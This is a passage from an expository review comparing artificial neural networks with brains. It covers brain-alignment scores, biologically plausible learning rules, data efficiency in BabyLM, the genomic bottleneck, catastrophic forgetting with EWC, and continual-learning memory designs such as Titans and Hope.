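In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues applied the linear method to networks trained to name the objects in photographs. They compared the networks with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the monkey visual pathway where cells respond to objects. These networks matched IT better than a network trained directly on the recordings, according to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). Later work, summarised in *STSBench*, found that the order of the layers matched too, with early layers best predicting the first visual area and later layers best predicting IT and the area before it. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the best layer's predictions correlated at 0.88 with IT responses after correction for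 noise.

This was striking because nobody had trained those networks to imitate a brain. It suggested that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by building better classifiers. Brain-Score, an online leaderboard, lets researchers test this by submitting networks for comparison with private recordings. At first, better classifiers did tend to match the brain better. An early analysis found a correlation of 0.92 between a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and how well it predicted activity in IT, though the link was weaker among the best networks.

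The link between a network's accuracy and its resemblance to the brain has since reversed. Linsley, Feng and Serre found that Brain-Score results improved until networks classified about 70% of ImageNet correctly. At that point, the networks explained about half of the variation in activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Networks with higher accuracy did worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that names objects better than people do, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019.

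*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) had already reported the same decline across 135 networks. Transformers, extra training data and supposedly more natural training methods made no difference. The study's own recordings covered only 95 neurons and 14 pictures for each of two monkeys, but the decline also appeared in three larger datasets from Brain-Score.

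The likely reason is that accurate networks learned to use different parts of the picture than people do. People marked the parts they found most useful for recognising an object, but the best classifiers tended to rely on other things, such as background textures. Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks to name objects while relying on the parts people had marked. These networks predicted IT significantly better than any ordinary network, and earlier work had found that this kind of training did not reduce accuracy. This suggests that the mismatch came more from the networks' training than from their design.

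Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend in human fMRI data, where better classifiers matched the brain better. Typical scores reached about 60% of the noise ceiling in some higher visual areas. The two findings may be compatible. A voxel averages over many cells, so a network could match the average without matching individual cells. A correlation across weak and strong networks can also be positive even if the match declines among the strongest. It is still unclear whether better classifiers are becoming less like human brains, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a closer match to monkey neurons.

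### What language models share with the brain

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. The language model GPT2-XL did best, and on one set it explained 100% of the variation not attributed to noise. Some researchers took this as a sign that the brain, like the model, learns language by predicting the next word. Even models with random weights did better than chance, which seemed to show that the transformer design was brain-like even without training.

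Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found simpler explanations. In the main set, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the scanner took one image after each sentence. Images taken close together in time look alike, whatever the person is reading. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random into training and test sets, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. The map could then score well using only information about which passage a sentence came from.

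To show how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that represented only which images came from the same passage and how close together they were. It contained no information about language, yet it beat GPT2-XL in both experiments in that set.

They then put each passage entirely in either the training or the test data, so that no test sentence had a neighbour in training. With this split, GPT2-XL explained only 3.2% and 3.7% of the raw variation in the two experiments. The table shows what percentage of this fit simpler features could also explain.

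| Features, added one after another | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| A fixed list of numbers for each word | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| Which sense of the word is meant | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| Sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

The fixed lists give "mouse" the same numbers in a sentence about computers as in one about cats. Language models are distinctive because they interpret words in context, but that ability added little here. Sentence length and position explained nearly all of the fit for GPT2-XL with random weights, so its score was not evidence that transformers are naturally brain-like.

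These recordings are small, and Feghhi and colleagues accept that more data per person might reveal a larger gap between simple and complex features. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* later checked a wide range of models and recordings and also found that random splitting was a problem. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested the match using stories in Mandarin, English and French. The match held in all three languages, but representations of words in context did not consistently match brain activity better than fixed ones.

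*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found, however, that the match survives when researchers reduce the number of dimensions, so it isn't simply an accident of fitting many numbers to a few scans. The paper also found that the match appears only in models trained on human language. Language models and brains probably share something about the meanings of words, but that doesn't mean they process language in the same way.

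### What a good match leaves untested

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that deep learning models of the mind need severe tests, which a wrong model would probably fail. By this standard, a high prediction score is weak evidence for a model, because very different systems can score highly.

Suppose every bird in a set of photographs has sky behind it and every car has road. A system that recognises shapes and one that recognises only backgrounds will both treat two birds as alike and a bird and a car as different, so representational similarity analysis will rate the two systems as very similar. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* demonstrates this kind of error in simulations. It recommends changing the images to separate the possible causes of the similarity, for example by putting the birds on roads.

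Linear maps have a related weakness, because fitting the weights can make a poor model look good. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision models. They used one model to generate artificial "human" judgements, fitted all 20 to the results, and checked whether that model fitted best. The best-fitting model wasn't always the one that had generated the judgements.

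The matching order of layers and brain areas doesn't prove much either. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained two networks directly on human brain scans. One predicted four visual areas jointly and learned a hierarchy. The other, which had a separate branch for each area, predicted them accurately without learning a hierarchy. Yamins and DiCarlo's comparison with a network trained on recordings also looks less decisive now. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, networks trained only on a large set of brain scans predicted new scans about as well as the best networks trained to recognize objects.

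A more demanding test compares relations between brain areas. One area's activity predicts activity in some other areas well and in others badly, and this pattern is very stable from person to person. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that even top-ranked vision models often fail to reproduce it. Models that scored equally well on the usual measure differed sharply on this test.

Čevora (2019), in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that networks process images somewhat as brains do because engineers designed them that way, and that similar results don't reveal a shared mechanism. The point about design fits convolutional networks well, since Fukushima copied their basic plan from the visual cortex.

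### Does a closer match make a model more capable?

Correlations between brain scores and ability can't settle this, but researchers can change how closely a model matches the brain and measure the effect on its ability. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) did this by training language models to make their internal activity resemble fMRI recordings for 627 sentences. The models' similarity score rose from 0.095 to about 0.34, but training towards scrambled targets, which no longer matched the right sentences, raised it to 0.31, so real brain data accounted for only 0.028 of the increase.

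The extra resemblance brought no clear gain in ability. Models trained on brain data scored 74.5% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, while ordinary models scored 74.1%. With 20 training runs each, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The experiment used one small set of recordings and one measure of similarity, so richer data might still help.

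*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to match the brain less well. For the language model BERT, the match fell significantly for six participants, but word prediction did not change significantly. A weaker match therefore does not necessarily harm word prediction, though it may harm other language abilities.

*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) found that teaching models to follow instructions generally improved their brain scores, which would suggest that making models more useful also makes them more brain-like. However, the study has the same methodological problem as the work by Schrimpf and colleagues, because it also split the sentences at random.

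So far, image classifiers have improved while matching monkey neurons less well, and language models have come to resemble the brain slightly more without clearly improving at grammar. These results cover naming objects and judging sentences. Nobody has shown whether a closer match to the brain would help a model learn unfamiliar tasks.

### Why brains probably don't use backpropagation

A network could still learn as the brain does even if its activity looked different. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) report in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* that optimising a layered network predicts how the inferior temporal cortex changes after monkeys train on objects. But the brain could make similar changes by a different method from the network's, and it is unlikely to use backpropagation.

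The difficulty appears in a network with one hidden layer. Let W₂ be the table of weights from the hidden units to the outputs. Backpropagation calculates each hidden unit's error like this:

hidden error = (W₂ᵀ × output error) × slope of f

The small T means "transposed", which here means using the same weights in the opposite direction. Suppose that hidden unit A feeds output 1 with a weight of 0.5 and output 2 with a weight of −1. Suppose also that output 1 is 0.2 too high and output 2 is 0.1 too low, so their errors are 0.2 and −0.1. If the slope of f is 1, A's error is 0.5 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.2. A should therefore be less active, which would lower output 1 and raise output 2.

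To calculate this, A needs each output's error multiplied by the weight of A's connection to that output. A computer looks up the weights. In a brain, signals cross a synapse in one direction, so the errors would have to return through other synapses. Each of those would have to match the strength of its forward partner, even as that strength changed. This is called the weight transport problem. *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) notes that such exact copying has no biological support.

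Čevora finds the objection less damaging, because brain cells form assemblies with feedback connections that might carry errors back. He also says that if backpropagation were a prominent feature of brains, it should be fairly easy to observe, but that nobody had convincingly observed it by 2019.

Trained networks also differ from brains in the signs of their connections. According to Dale's principle, a neuron releases the same chemical messenger at all its synapses, so brain modellers usually make a unit's outgoing connections either all excitatory or all inhibitory. In an ordinary artificial network, one unit can excite some units and inhibit others, and training can turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one.

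### Learning without copied weights

Feedback alignment avoids the copying by sending errors back through fixed random weights. If A's random feedback weights were 0.3 and −0.4, its error would be 0.3 × 0.2 + (−0.4) × (−0.1) = 0.1, which is half the correct value but moves A in the right direction. With weights of −0.3 and 0.4, the error would be −0.1, which would move A in the wrong direction.

The network can still learn in the second case because its forward weights adapt to the feedback. Suppose the random feedback makes A more active whenever output 1 is too low. The usual update strengthens connections from active units to an output that is too low, so the weight from A to output 1 tends to become positive. Making A more active then raises output 1. If the feedback has the opposite sign, the weight tends to become negative, and the feedback is again correct. A variant called direct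 feedback alignment sends the output errors straight to every hidden layer instead of passing them back layer by layer.

Predictive coding works by letting activity settle before any weights change. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network adjusts its hidden activity to make the prediction errors as small as possible overall. Take a chain with an input of 1, a first weight of 0.5, a second weight of 1 and a correct output of 1:

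1. Going forwards, the hidden unit's activity is 0.5 and so is the output, which should have been 1.
2. The network holds the output at 1 and lets the hidden unit settle. Its activity h is pulled towards 0.5 by the input and towards 1 by the output. The sum (h − 0.5)² + (1 − h)² is smallest at h = 0.75.
3. This leaves an error of 0.25 at the hidden unit and another of 0.25 at the output.
4. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at its receiving end and the activity at its sending end. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.525 and about 1.019, which raises the next forward output from 0.5 to about 0.535.

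The weight updates need only information available at the connection, so Yamada and colleagues count predictive coding among the methods that avoid weight transport. But step 2 depends on how strongly the hidden unit affects the output, and standard versions again use matching forward and backward weights for this. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) describes this as one of the method's main biological difficulties and mentions a 2022 version that removes it.

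### How well do these rules perform?

In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that biologically motivated learning rules generally struggled beyond simple benchmarks. Results have improved somewhat since then. By 2020, for example, other researchers had used direct feedback alignment to train transformers.

Yamada and colleagues at Sakana AI tested a learning rule called error diffusion in networks that obey Dale's principle. Each hidden unit receives the error of one assigned output, and there are no backward weights. The table compares error diffusion with direct feedback alignment, which does not obey Dale's principle, and with backpropagation. The first two rows give accuracy on images, and the others give points for controlling a simulated body or playing Craftax, a game of exploration. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

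| Task | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | Error diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | – | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | – | 69.1% | 61.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,520 | 5,581 | 5,494 |
| Ant | 6,740 | – | 6,891 |
| Humanoid | 8,478 | – | 6,670 |
| Craftax | 27.0 | 19.8 | 20.9 |

Both biologically plausible rules clearly beat backpropagation on HalfCheetah but fell behind it on the more complex Craftax. Yamada and colleagues describe 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as far from competitive with ordinary training. The HalfCheetah result is also little evidence about generalisation, because it measures how well each system learned to control one simulated body.

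*Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) describes a learning rule that doesn't send errors backward through the hidden layers. Connections in those layers grow stronger when the units at both ends are active together, as Hebb proposed, and units compete so that they don't all learn the same thing. The output layer also learns by changing its weights slightly at random and checking whether the result improves. A network with two hidden layers scored 97.34% on MNIST with this rule, against 98.53% with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 the gap was wider, at 46.07% against 55.27%.

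None of these trials shows a plausible rule generalising better than backpropagation beyond small tasks. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of the field, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) find that the largest demonstrated systems still depend on backpropagation or its close relatives. They attribute this partly to hardware. Current AI chips run scattered local updates less efficiently than the large, dense calculations that suit backpropagation. Plausible rules might therefore perform better on different chips, although nobody has shown that they would catch up.

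### Adding one feature at a time

Researchers can also keep ordinary training methods and add a single feature of the brain. Leon tried seven such features in small networks, on tasks where a network first memorises its training examples and generalises only much later. One task is to determine whether a few hidden positions in a string of ones and zeros contain an odd number of ones.

Homeostasis, which regulates each unit's activity so that a few units don't dominate while others stay inactive, helped most. Removing unneeded connections came second. The other five features, including inhibition between neighbouring units, had smaller or less consistent effects. Leon suggests trying homeostasis in large language models, but results from two toy tasks are weak evidence that it would help there.

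*Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization* (Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova, 2026) compared ordinary networks with circuits modelled on the nerve circuits that generate rhythmic movement in animals. Both were used to control a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. The largest rhythm circuit had 36 adjustable parameters. An ordinary network with 10,065 walked 47% faster, but the rhythm circuits were not significantly worse on speed overall. When the score also penalised forceful movements, the rhythm circuits beat ordinary networks trained by gradient descent. Their built-in bias towards rhythm is useful for walking but would be of little use for a task such as reading.

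### Robustness and energy

The best evidence that a plausible learning rule has an advantage comes from tests on images altered slightly to fool a network. The accuracy of Inoue and colleagues' networks stayed stable on these images, while that of networks trained with backpropagation fell sharply. Inoue and colleagues' networks were also more accurate after seeing only one labelled example of each class, reaching 45% to 55%.

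These comparisons were not quite fair to backpropagation, because Inoue and colleagues ran them on networks whose weights could not be negative, a restriction that suits their rule but not backpropagation. With ten hidden layers under this restriction, backpropagation scored 11.35% on MNIST, about the same as guessing among the ten digits, while their rule scored 91.33%. The comparisons therefore don't show that their rule would make ordinary networks, which allow negative weights, more robust.

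Energy savings from imitating the brain are still mostly a hope. Brains use little power, but copying a feature of the brain on an ordinary computer can increase the computation needed for training. Yamada and colleagues' networks needed about four times as many weights as an unrestricted network of the same width, and the trial-and-error part of Inoue and colleagues' rule needed much longer training. Any saving would probably have to come from special hardware. Direct feedback alignment has already run on a chip that computes with light, and some chips imitate the brain's sparse electrical pulses. Al Mubasher and Awad caution that such chips don't, by themselves, provide a learning rule that works at large scale.

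## Why do people learn from less data, and keep learning?

People and language models learn differently, however similar their internal activity may look. People learn to talk from far fewer words than a model is trained on. They also keep learning all their lives, while a model's weights usually stop changing once its developers release it.

### Counting the words

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a yearly contest to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main word limits, 100 million and 10 million. A child who hears 20,000 words a day, or 7.3 million a year, would take almost 14 years to hear 100 million words and about 16 months to hear 10 million.

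Even small research models are trained on far more text. For *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so that is about 75 billion words, or 750 times BabyLM's larger limit. Commercial models are trained on trillions of tokens, and each trillion is 7,500 times the limit.

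These ratios make models look worse than they are, because models also learn far more than a child does. No 14-year-old knows as much law, chemistry and programming as a current model. A fairer comparison would train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and test what it learns, as BabyLM does.

### Training on a child's share of text

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that BabyLM entries may train on their text up to ten times, with no limit on computing power. In 2025 a masked language model called AMLM won the 10-million-word track on ordinary language tasks. Most chatbots learn by predicting the next word, while a masked model learns by predicting words hidden throughout a passage from the words on both sides. AMLM also changed which words were more likely to be hidden as training went on.

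Masking probably suits small amounts of text because it can hide different words on each pass. Next-word prediction gives a model the same nine words to predict every time it sees a ten-word sentence, while masking can hide two of the ten words in 45 different ways. Other strong entries combined the two methods. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the fourth contest.

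The contest is better evidence about grammar than about intelligence. Its main tests are of syntax, and a model can prefer "the dogs bark" to "the dogs barks" without being able to plan a journey. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* treats some of the other tests, including one on keeping track of objects, as noisier. Also, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first contest's text was of a kind that children plausibly meet, and the rest included Wikipedia.

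*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) objects that a model trained on so little data mostly reflects its inductive bias, which comes from its design, training method and starting weights. That makes it hard to draw conclusions about people from such a model. But it also suggests that the gap might come from different starting points, since a learner with little data depends heavily on where it starts, and evolution produced the child's starting point.

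### Could evolution have done the training?

One common reply to the word counts is that a newborn doesn't start from scratch, because evolution has been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years. On this view, a language model needs so much text to make up for lacking that inheritance.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador agrees with part of this. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Animals are born with highly structured wiring, which lets them learn very quickly. But the genome is far too small to store that wiring connection by connection. The forum post *evolution could encode the brain in dna* supplies figures for the calculation:

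1. The human genome has 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits, so the genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes.
2. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. The post allows at least four bits for each synapse's strength and four for which nearby cell it connects to. That makes one byte per synapse, or 100,000 gigabytes in all.
3. The wiring therefore needs about 130,000 times as much space as the genome has. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have one bit for every 16,000 synapses.

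The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. It takes nine bits to identify one of 302 neurons, so listing both ends of every synapse would take 7,000 × 18 = 126,000 bits. Zador puts the worm's genome at about 100 million bits, far more than it would need to specify every connection.

A human genome couldn't hold even a small language model. At two bytes per weight, the 1.3-billion-weight networks above take up 2.6 gigabytes, more than three times the genome's capacity.

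Zador concludes that the genome has to encode the brain's wiring as compact rules, a constraint he calls the "genomic bottleneck". For example, a hypothetical rule that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another type could wire up millions of cells. Zador and his colleague Alexei Koulakov suspect that the small genome may be an advantage, because it forces brains to adapt instead of relying on stored answers. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where both work, acknowledges that this is hard to demonstrate because nobody can rerun evolution.

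Evolution drew on a vast number of lives, but a child's genome holds less than a gigabyte. That inheritance is more like a network's design than its trained weights, so it is misleading to say that "evolution did the pretraining." The calculation doesn't show which inherited rules help children learn language, or whether engineers could copy them.

### What a word count leaves out

Children also take in much more than words. A child who hears "the cup fell" may be looking at the cup, and may have felt its weight and pushed it off the table herself, while a language model trained on text gets only the sentence.

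Pushing the cup is especially informative because the child chooses the experiment. She can push a spoon next, or push the cup more gently, and see what changes. A model that learns from existing text needs somebody to have made the comparison and written it down.

These extra experiences can't explain the whole gap in language, since children born blind learn to talk too. BabyLM has sometimes run separate tracks for models that learn from more than text and for small models that learn by interacting with a larger one. Such tracks could help researchers estimate how many words of text each kind of experience can replace.

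### Learning a second task

When learning a new task overwrites an old one, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. To see how it happens, suppose a single unit has one input for a light and one for a tone, and both weights start at zero.

1. In task A, the light alone means food, so the output should be 1. Training raises the light's weight to 1. The tone is silent, so its weight stays at 0.
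2. In task B, the light and the tone together mean no food, so the output should be 0. At first it is 1. Because both inputs are on, gradient descent lowers both weights equally, until they reach 0.5 and −0.5 and cancel out.
3. Back in task A, the light alone now gives 0.5 instead of 1.

The unit can solve both tasks with weights of 1 and −1, and gradient descent finds those weights if examples of the two tasks alternate. The unit forgot because it trained on one task at a time.

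*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the effect in a deep network that read handwritten digits. Each task used one random shuffle of the pixels for every image, and the next task used a different shuffle. When the network moved on to a new shuffle, its errors on the old one rose steeply.

### Fast and slow memory

Experience replay in DQN, the Atari player, draws on a 1995 theory of memory called complementary learning systems. In the example above, the fast-learning hippocampus would have stored the trials with the light alone and would replay them while the slower cortex learned about the tone. The cortex would then alternate between both kinds of trial, so it could reach 1 and −1. The cortex has to learn slowly because a large change after every event would fit the latest event and disturb everything else it had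 learned.

Behrouz and colleagues describe evidence for replay, in which the hippocampus repeats recent patterns during brief bursts of activity called ripples, coordinated with slow waves in the sleeping cortex. As the theory would predict, damage to the hippocampus can prevent people from forming new long-term memories while leaving old ones intact.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for artificial networks that learn many tasks one after another, because the store of old examples has to grow with the number of tasks. They looked for a method that kept no old examples.

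### Protecting the weights that matter

When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow stronger and parts of them enlarge. The enlarged parts persist for months while the mouse learns other things. If experimenters selectively erase them, the mouse loses the skill. This suggests that the brain protects the connections a skill depends on.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) imitates this by changing what the network minimises when it learns task B:

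loss = error on B + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

- The error on B is what ordinary training would reduce.
- θᵢ is the present value of weight i, and θᵢᴬ is its value at the end of task A. The squared difference acts like a spring that pulls the weight back to its old value.
- Fᵢ sets how stiff that spring is. It is an estimate, called the Fisher information, of how sharply performance on task A would suffer if weight i moved.
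- λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.
- Σᵢ means that the springs of all the weights count together.

In the example, F is 0 for the tone's weight, because task A never used the tone, and 1 for the light's weight. Changes to the light's weight are now penalized, while the tone's weight can change freely. Training on task B therefore ends with the weights at 1 and −1, and the unit retains what it learned from task A.

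Equal springs would do worse. With F = 1 for both weights and λ = 1, training stops at about 0.67 and −0.33, so the light alone gives 0.67 instead of 1, and the light with the tone gives 0.33 instead of 0. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern with their shuffled digits, where equal springs reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly.

With EWC, their network learned a long series of shuffles with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained a program on ten Atari games in turn, giving it up to one point per game, with a full point for human-level play. Without EWC, it never scored more than one point in total, but with EWC it learned several games. But the program had other help, including a short-term replay store for each game and a few game-specific settings.

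A replication with the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) calls it promising but says questions about its wider use remain unresolved. One weakness is that EWC rates the importance of each weight separately. If task A depends only on the sum of two weights, the network could safely raise one and lower the other by the same amount, but EWC would resist both changes.

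### Working around frozen weights

Developers of current language models mostly avoid forgetting by not changing the weights after release. Behrouz and colleagues compare such a model to a person with amnesia, who remembers life before the illness and the last few minutes but nothing in between. The software around the model makes up for this in three main ways:

- A long context keeps the whole history of a job in the model's input, where in-context learning can use it.
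- Written notes let the model record what it has learned in a file, which the software shows it again later.
- Retrieval stores old material outside the model and fetches the pieces that seem relevant to the current step.

This works well enough that memory supplied by the harness made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But it doesn't do everything that learning does. In a standard transformer, every token draws on every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. Notes contain only what the model recorded, and retrieval helps only if it finds the right note. Practice also leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas an experienced nurse can give an injection without rereading notes on her earlier ones.

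### Do models improve with experience?

In June 2026, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues) tested these methods on six kinds of work. In one, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The model isn't told that the database stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. If it works this out early, it should need fewer searches later. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the model has learned is now wrong.

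A strong model could score well on such questions without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every question:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that a model makes when it has memory. If a model scores 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.6 = 25%. The table gives the average gain in percent for three models. Mem0 is a retrieval system. A dash marks a combination that Asawa and colleagues did not test.

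| Model | Whole history in the input | The model's own notes | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | – |

The largest gain by any system was 25.4%, so these models learned from experience but missed most of what they could have learned. They often held on to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them. GPT-5.4, when given its whole history, improved almost entirely by repeating one version of a task and carried little over to the next version.

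In Asawa and colleagues' test, elaborate systems for managing memory weren't worth their extra cost, though better software could change that. They conclude that simply keeping the full history beats such systems, but their results don't support a claim that strong. Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4, and Gemini did slightly better with notes, although the margins of error overlap.

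A harder test, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), followed in October. It consists of 120 professional jobs, each with five linked assignments, and an agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next. In one job, an engineer reviews the faults in a computer chip, diagnoses one, repairs the design, checks its security and writes the notice to customers. Even with feedback and a second try at each assignment, the best of 17 set-ups, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed only 47.7% of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 jobs.

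These scores are weaker evidence about learning than they seem. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and missing one means failure. An agent that met each requirement 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 44% of assignments that long. *Continual Learning Exam* also acknowledges that it has no comparison with agents whose memory is wiped between jobs, so it can't distinguish learning from ability the agent already had. Opus 5 passed 66% of the second assignments it reached and 70% of the fifth, which shows no sign of decline as earlier work accumulated, but the jobs that reached a fifth assignment may have been easier.

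The software made a large difference. With feedback, the six models tested in both harnesses averaged 28.2% in one and 16.8% in the other. Neither test included GPT-6 Astra or its successors. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) extends the approach to series of machine learning research projects and measures how an agent's earlier projects affect its later ones.

### Memory that changes during use

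Google researchers have tried letting part of the network keep learning while it runs, instead of adding notes to a frozen network. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines three kinds of memory. Attention over a limited stretch of text serves as short-term memory. A small network inside the larger one serves as long-term memory, and its weights change as it processes text. A third set of weights, fixed after training, holds general knowledge of the task.

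The long-term memory learns most from what it predicts badly, an idea taken from the finding that people remember surprising events better. It works like this:

1. For each token, the model computes a key and a value, as a transformer does, and the memory network tries to produce the value from the key.
2. The gradient of its error serves as a measure of surprise.
3. The memory's weights change by an amount S, which combines the new surprise with a fading trace of the previous change:

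   S(now) = η × S(before) − θ × gradient

4. A separate mechanism lets old contents decay, so that the memory doesn't fill up.

Here θ is a step size and η sets how slowly surprise fades. The trace matters because important details often follow a surprising moment. If θ = 0.2, η = 0.5 and a startling word has a gradient of −1, a weight changes by 0.2. If the next word is dull, with a gradient of −0.1, the weight changes by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12. Without the trace, it would change by only 0.02.

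The three researchers reported that Titans could handle more than two million tokens and find details in long texts more accurately than the models they compared it with. *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that the researchers released no code and left several design choices unclear, which made the results hard to reproduce. The design also has a limit, which *ATLAS* (2025) explains: such a memory typically keeps nothing it has learned once it is cleared for the next text. Titans is therefore more an improved short-term memory than a way to acquire lasting skills.

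Nested Learning, from some of the same researchers, tries to connect the two. Behrouz and colleagues point out that a transformer has only two speeds. Attention responds to every token, and the stored weights never change after training. Inspired by brain waves, which range from fast to slow, they designed a continuum memory system, a chain of blocks that update at different intervals between those extremes. Over 10,000 tokens, a block that updates every 512 tokens changes 19 times, and one that updates every 2,048 tokens changes 4 times. When a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still hold it and can pass it back.

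A model called Hope combines this chain with a version of Titans that also adjusts how it computes its own keys and values. The table compares an ordinary transformer with versions of Titans and Hope that have no attention. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense and reading questions, average | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Finding a number in 16,000 tokens | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
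| Finding the right line among many in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |

Hope did best on general questions but was much worse than the transformer at finding exact details. This makes sense, since Hope compresses its input while a transformer keeps all of it. A version of Hope with attention roughly matched the transformer on both search tests.

The tests of continual learning are more relevant here. Behrouz and colleagues gave a model material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then had it translate both into English. A model that relied on in-context learning alone did far worse than when it learned each language separately. Hope, with three extra levels of memory, almost matched the scores from learning the languages separately. Other tests had models sort customer requests and encyclopedia entries into categories that were introduced in stages. A version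 of Hope built on Meta's Llama 3 beat both EWC and a plain Llama 3 that had received the same amount of extra training.

An ablation suggests that Hope's brain-inspired continuum memory wasn't the main reason for its scores on ordinary language tasks. Removing that memory lowered accuracy on reasoning questions from 58.1% to 57.3%, while holding fixed the way Hope computes its values lowered accuracy to 55.1%. The ablation didn't cover the continual learning tasks, where the extra memory levels clearly helped. Behrouz and colleagues deliberately left out any counterpart to replay during sleep. They don't claim to have solved catastrophic forgetting, and they regard some forgetting as a consequence of storing new things in limited space.

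### Design, data or engineering?

The data gap probably comes mostly from differences in design between brains and models. Some of it comes from an uneven comparison, because children get more than words and models learn more than children do. But blind children learn to talk without seeing what words refer to, and the genome is too small to encode a trained network. The remaining explanation is that compact rules make a newborn brain quick to learn. More computing power doesn't seem to be a substitute for such rules, since the BabyLM contest doesn't limit it and success still depends on finding better ways to train. This conclusion rests on ruling out other explanations, and it would be stronger if someone had identified one of those rules and shown that it reduced the amount of text a model needs.

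Engineering explains more of the gap in continual learning. A company that keeps its old data can already prevent forgetting by retraining on the old and new data together, but doing this after every conversation costs too much. One set of frozen weights is also easier to test and can serve every customer, whereas weights that learned from each customer would need separate copies and repeated checks. The large differences between harnesses suggest that better software could still improve the workarounds a lot.

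Apart from the engineering, the design is still a problem, because gradient descent on shared weights overwrites old skills unless something protects them. EWC and Hope each reduce this forgetting in fairly small networks. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes a model's weights, but they hope others will add such methods to their benchmark. The clearest sign that a new design can close the gap would be a large model that updates its own weights and beats a frozen copy given the full history.

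## Did the Hierarchical Reasoning Model work because it resembled a brain?

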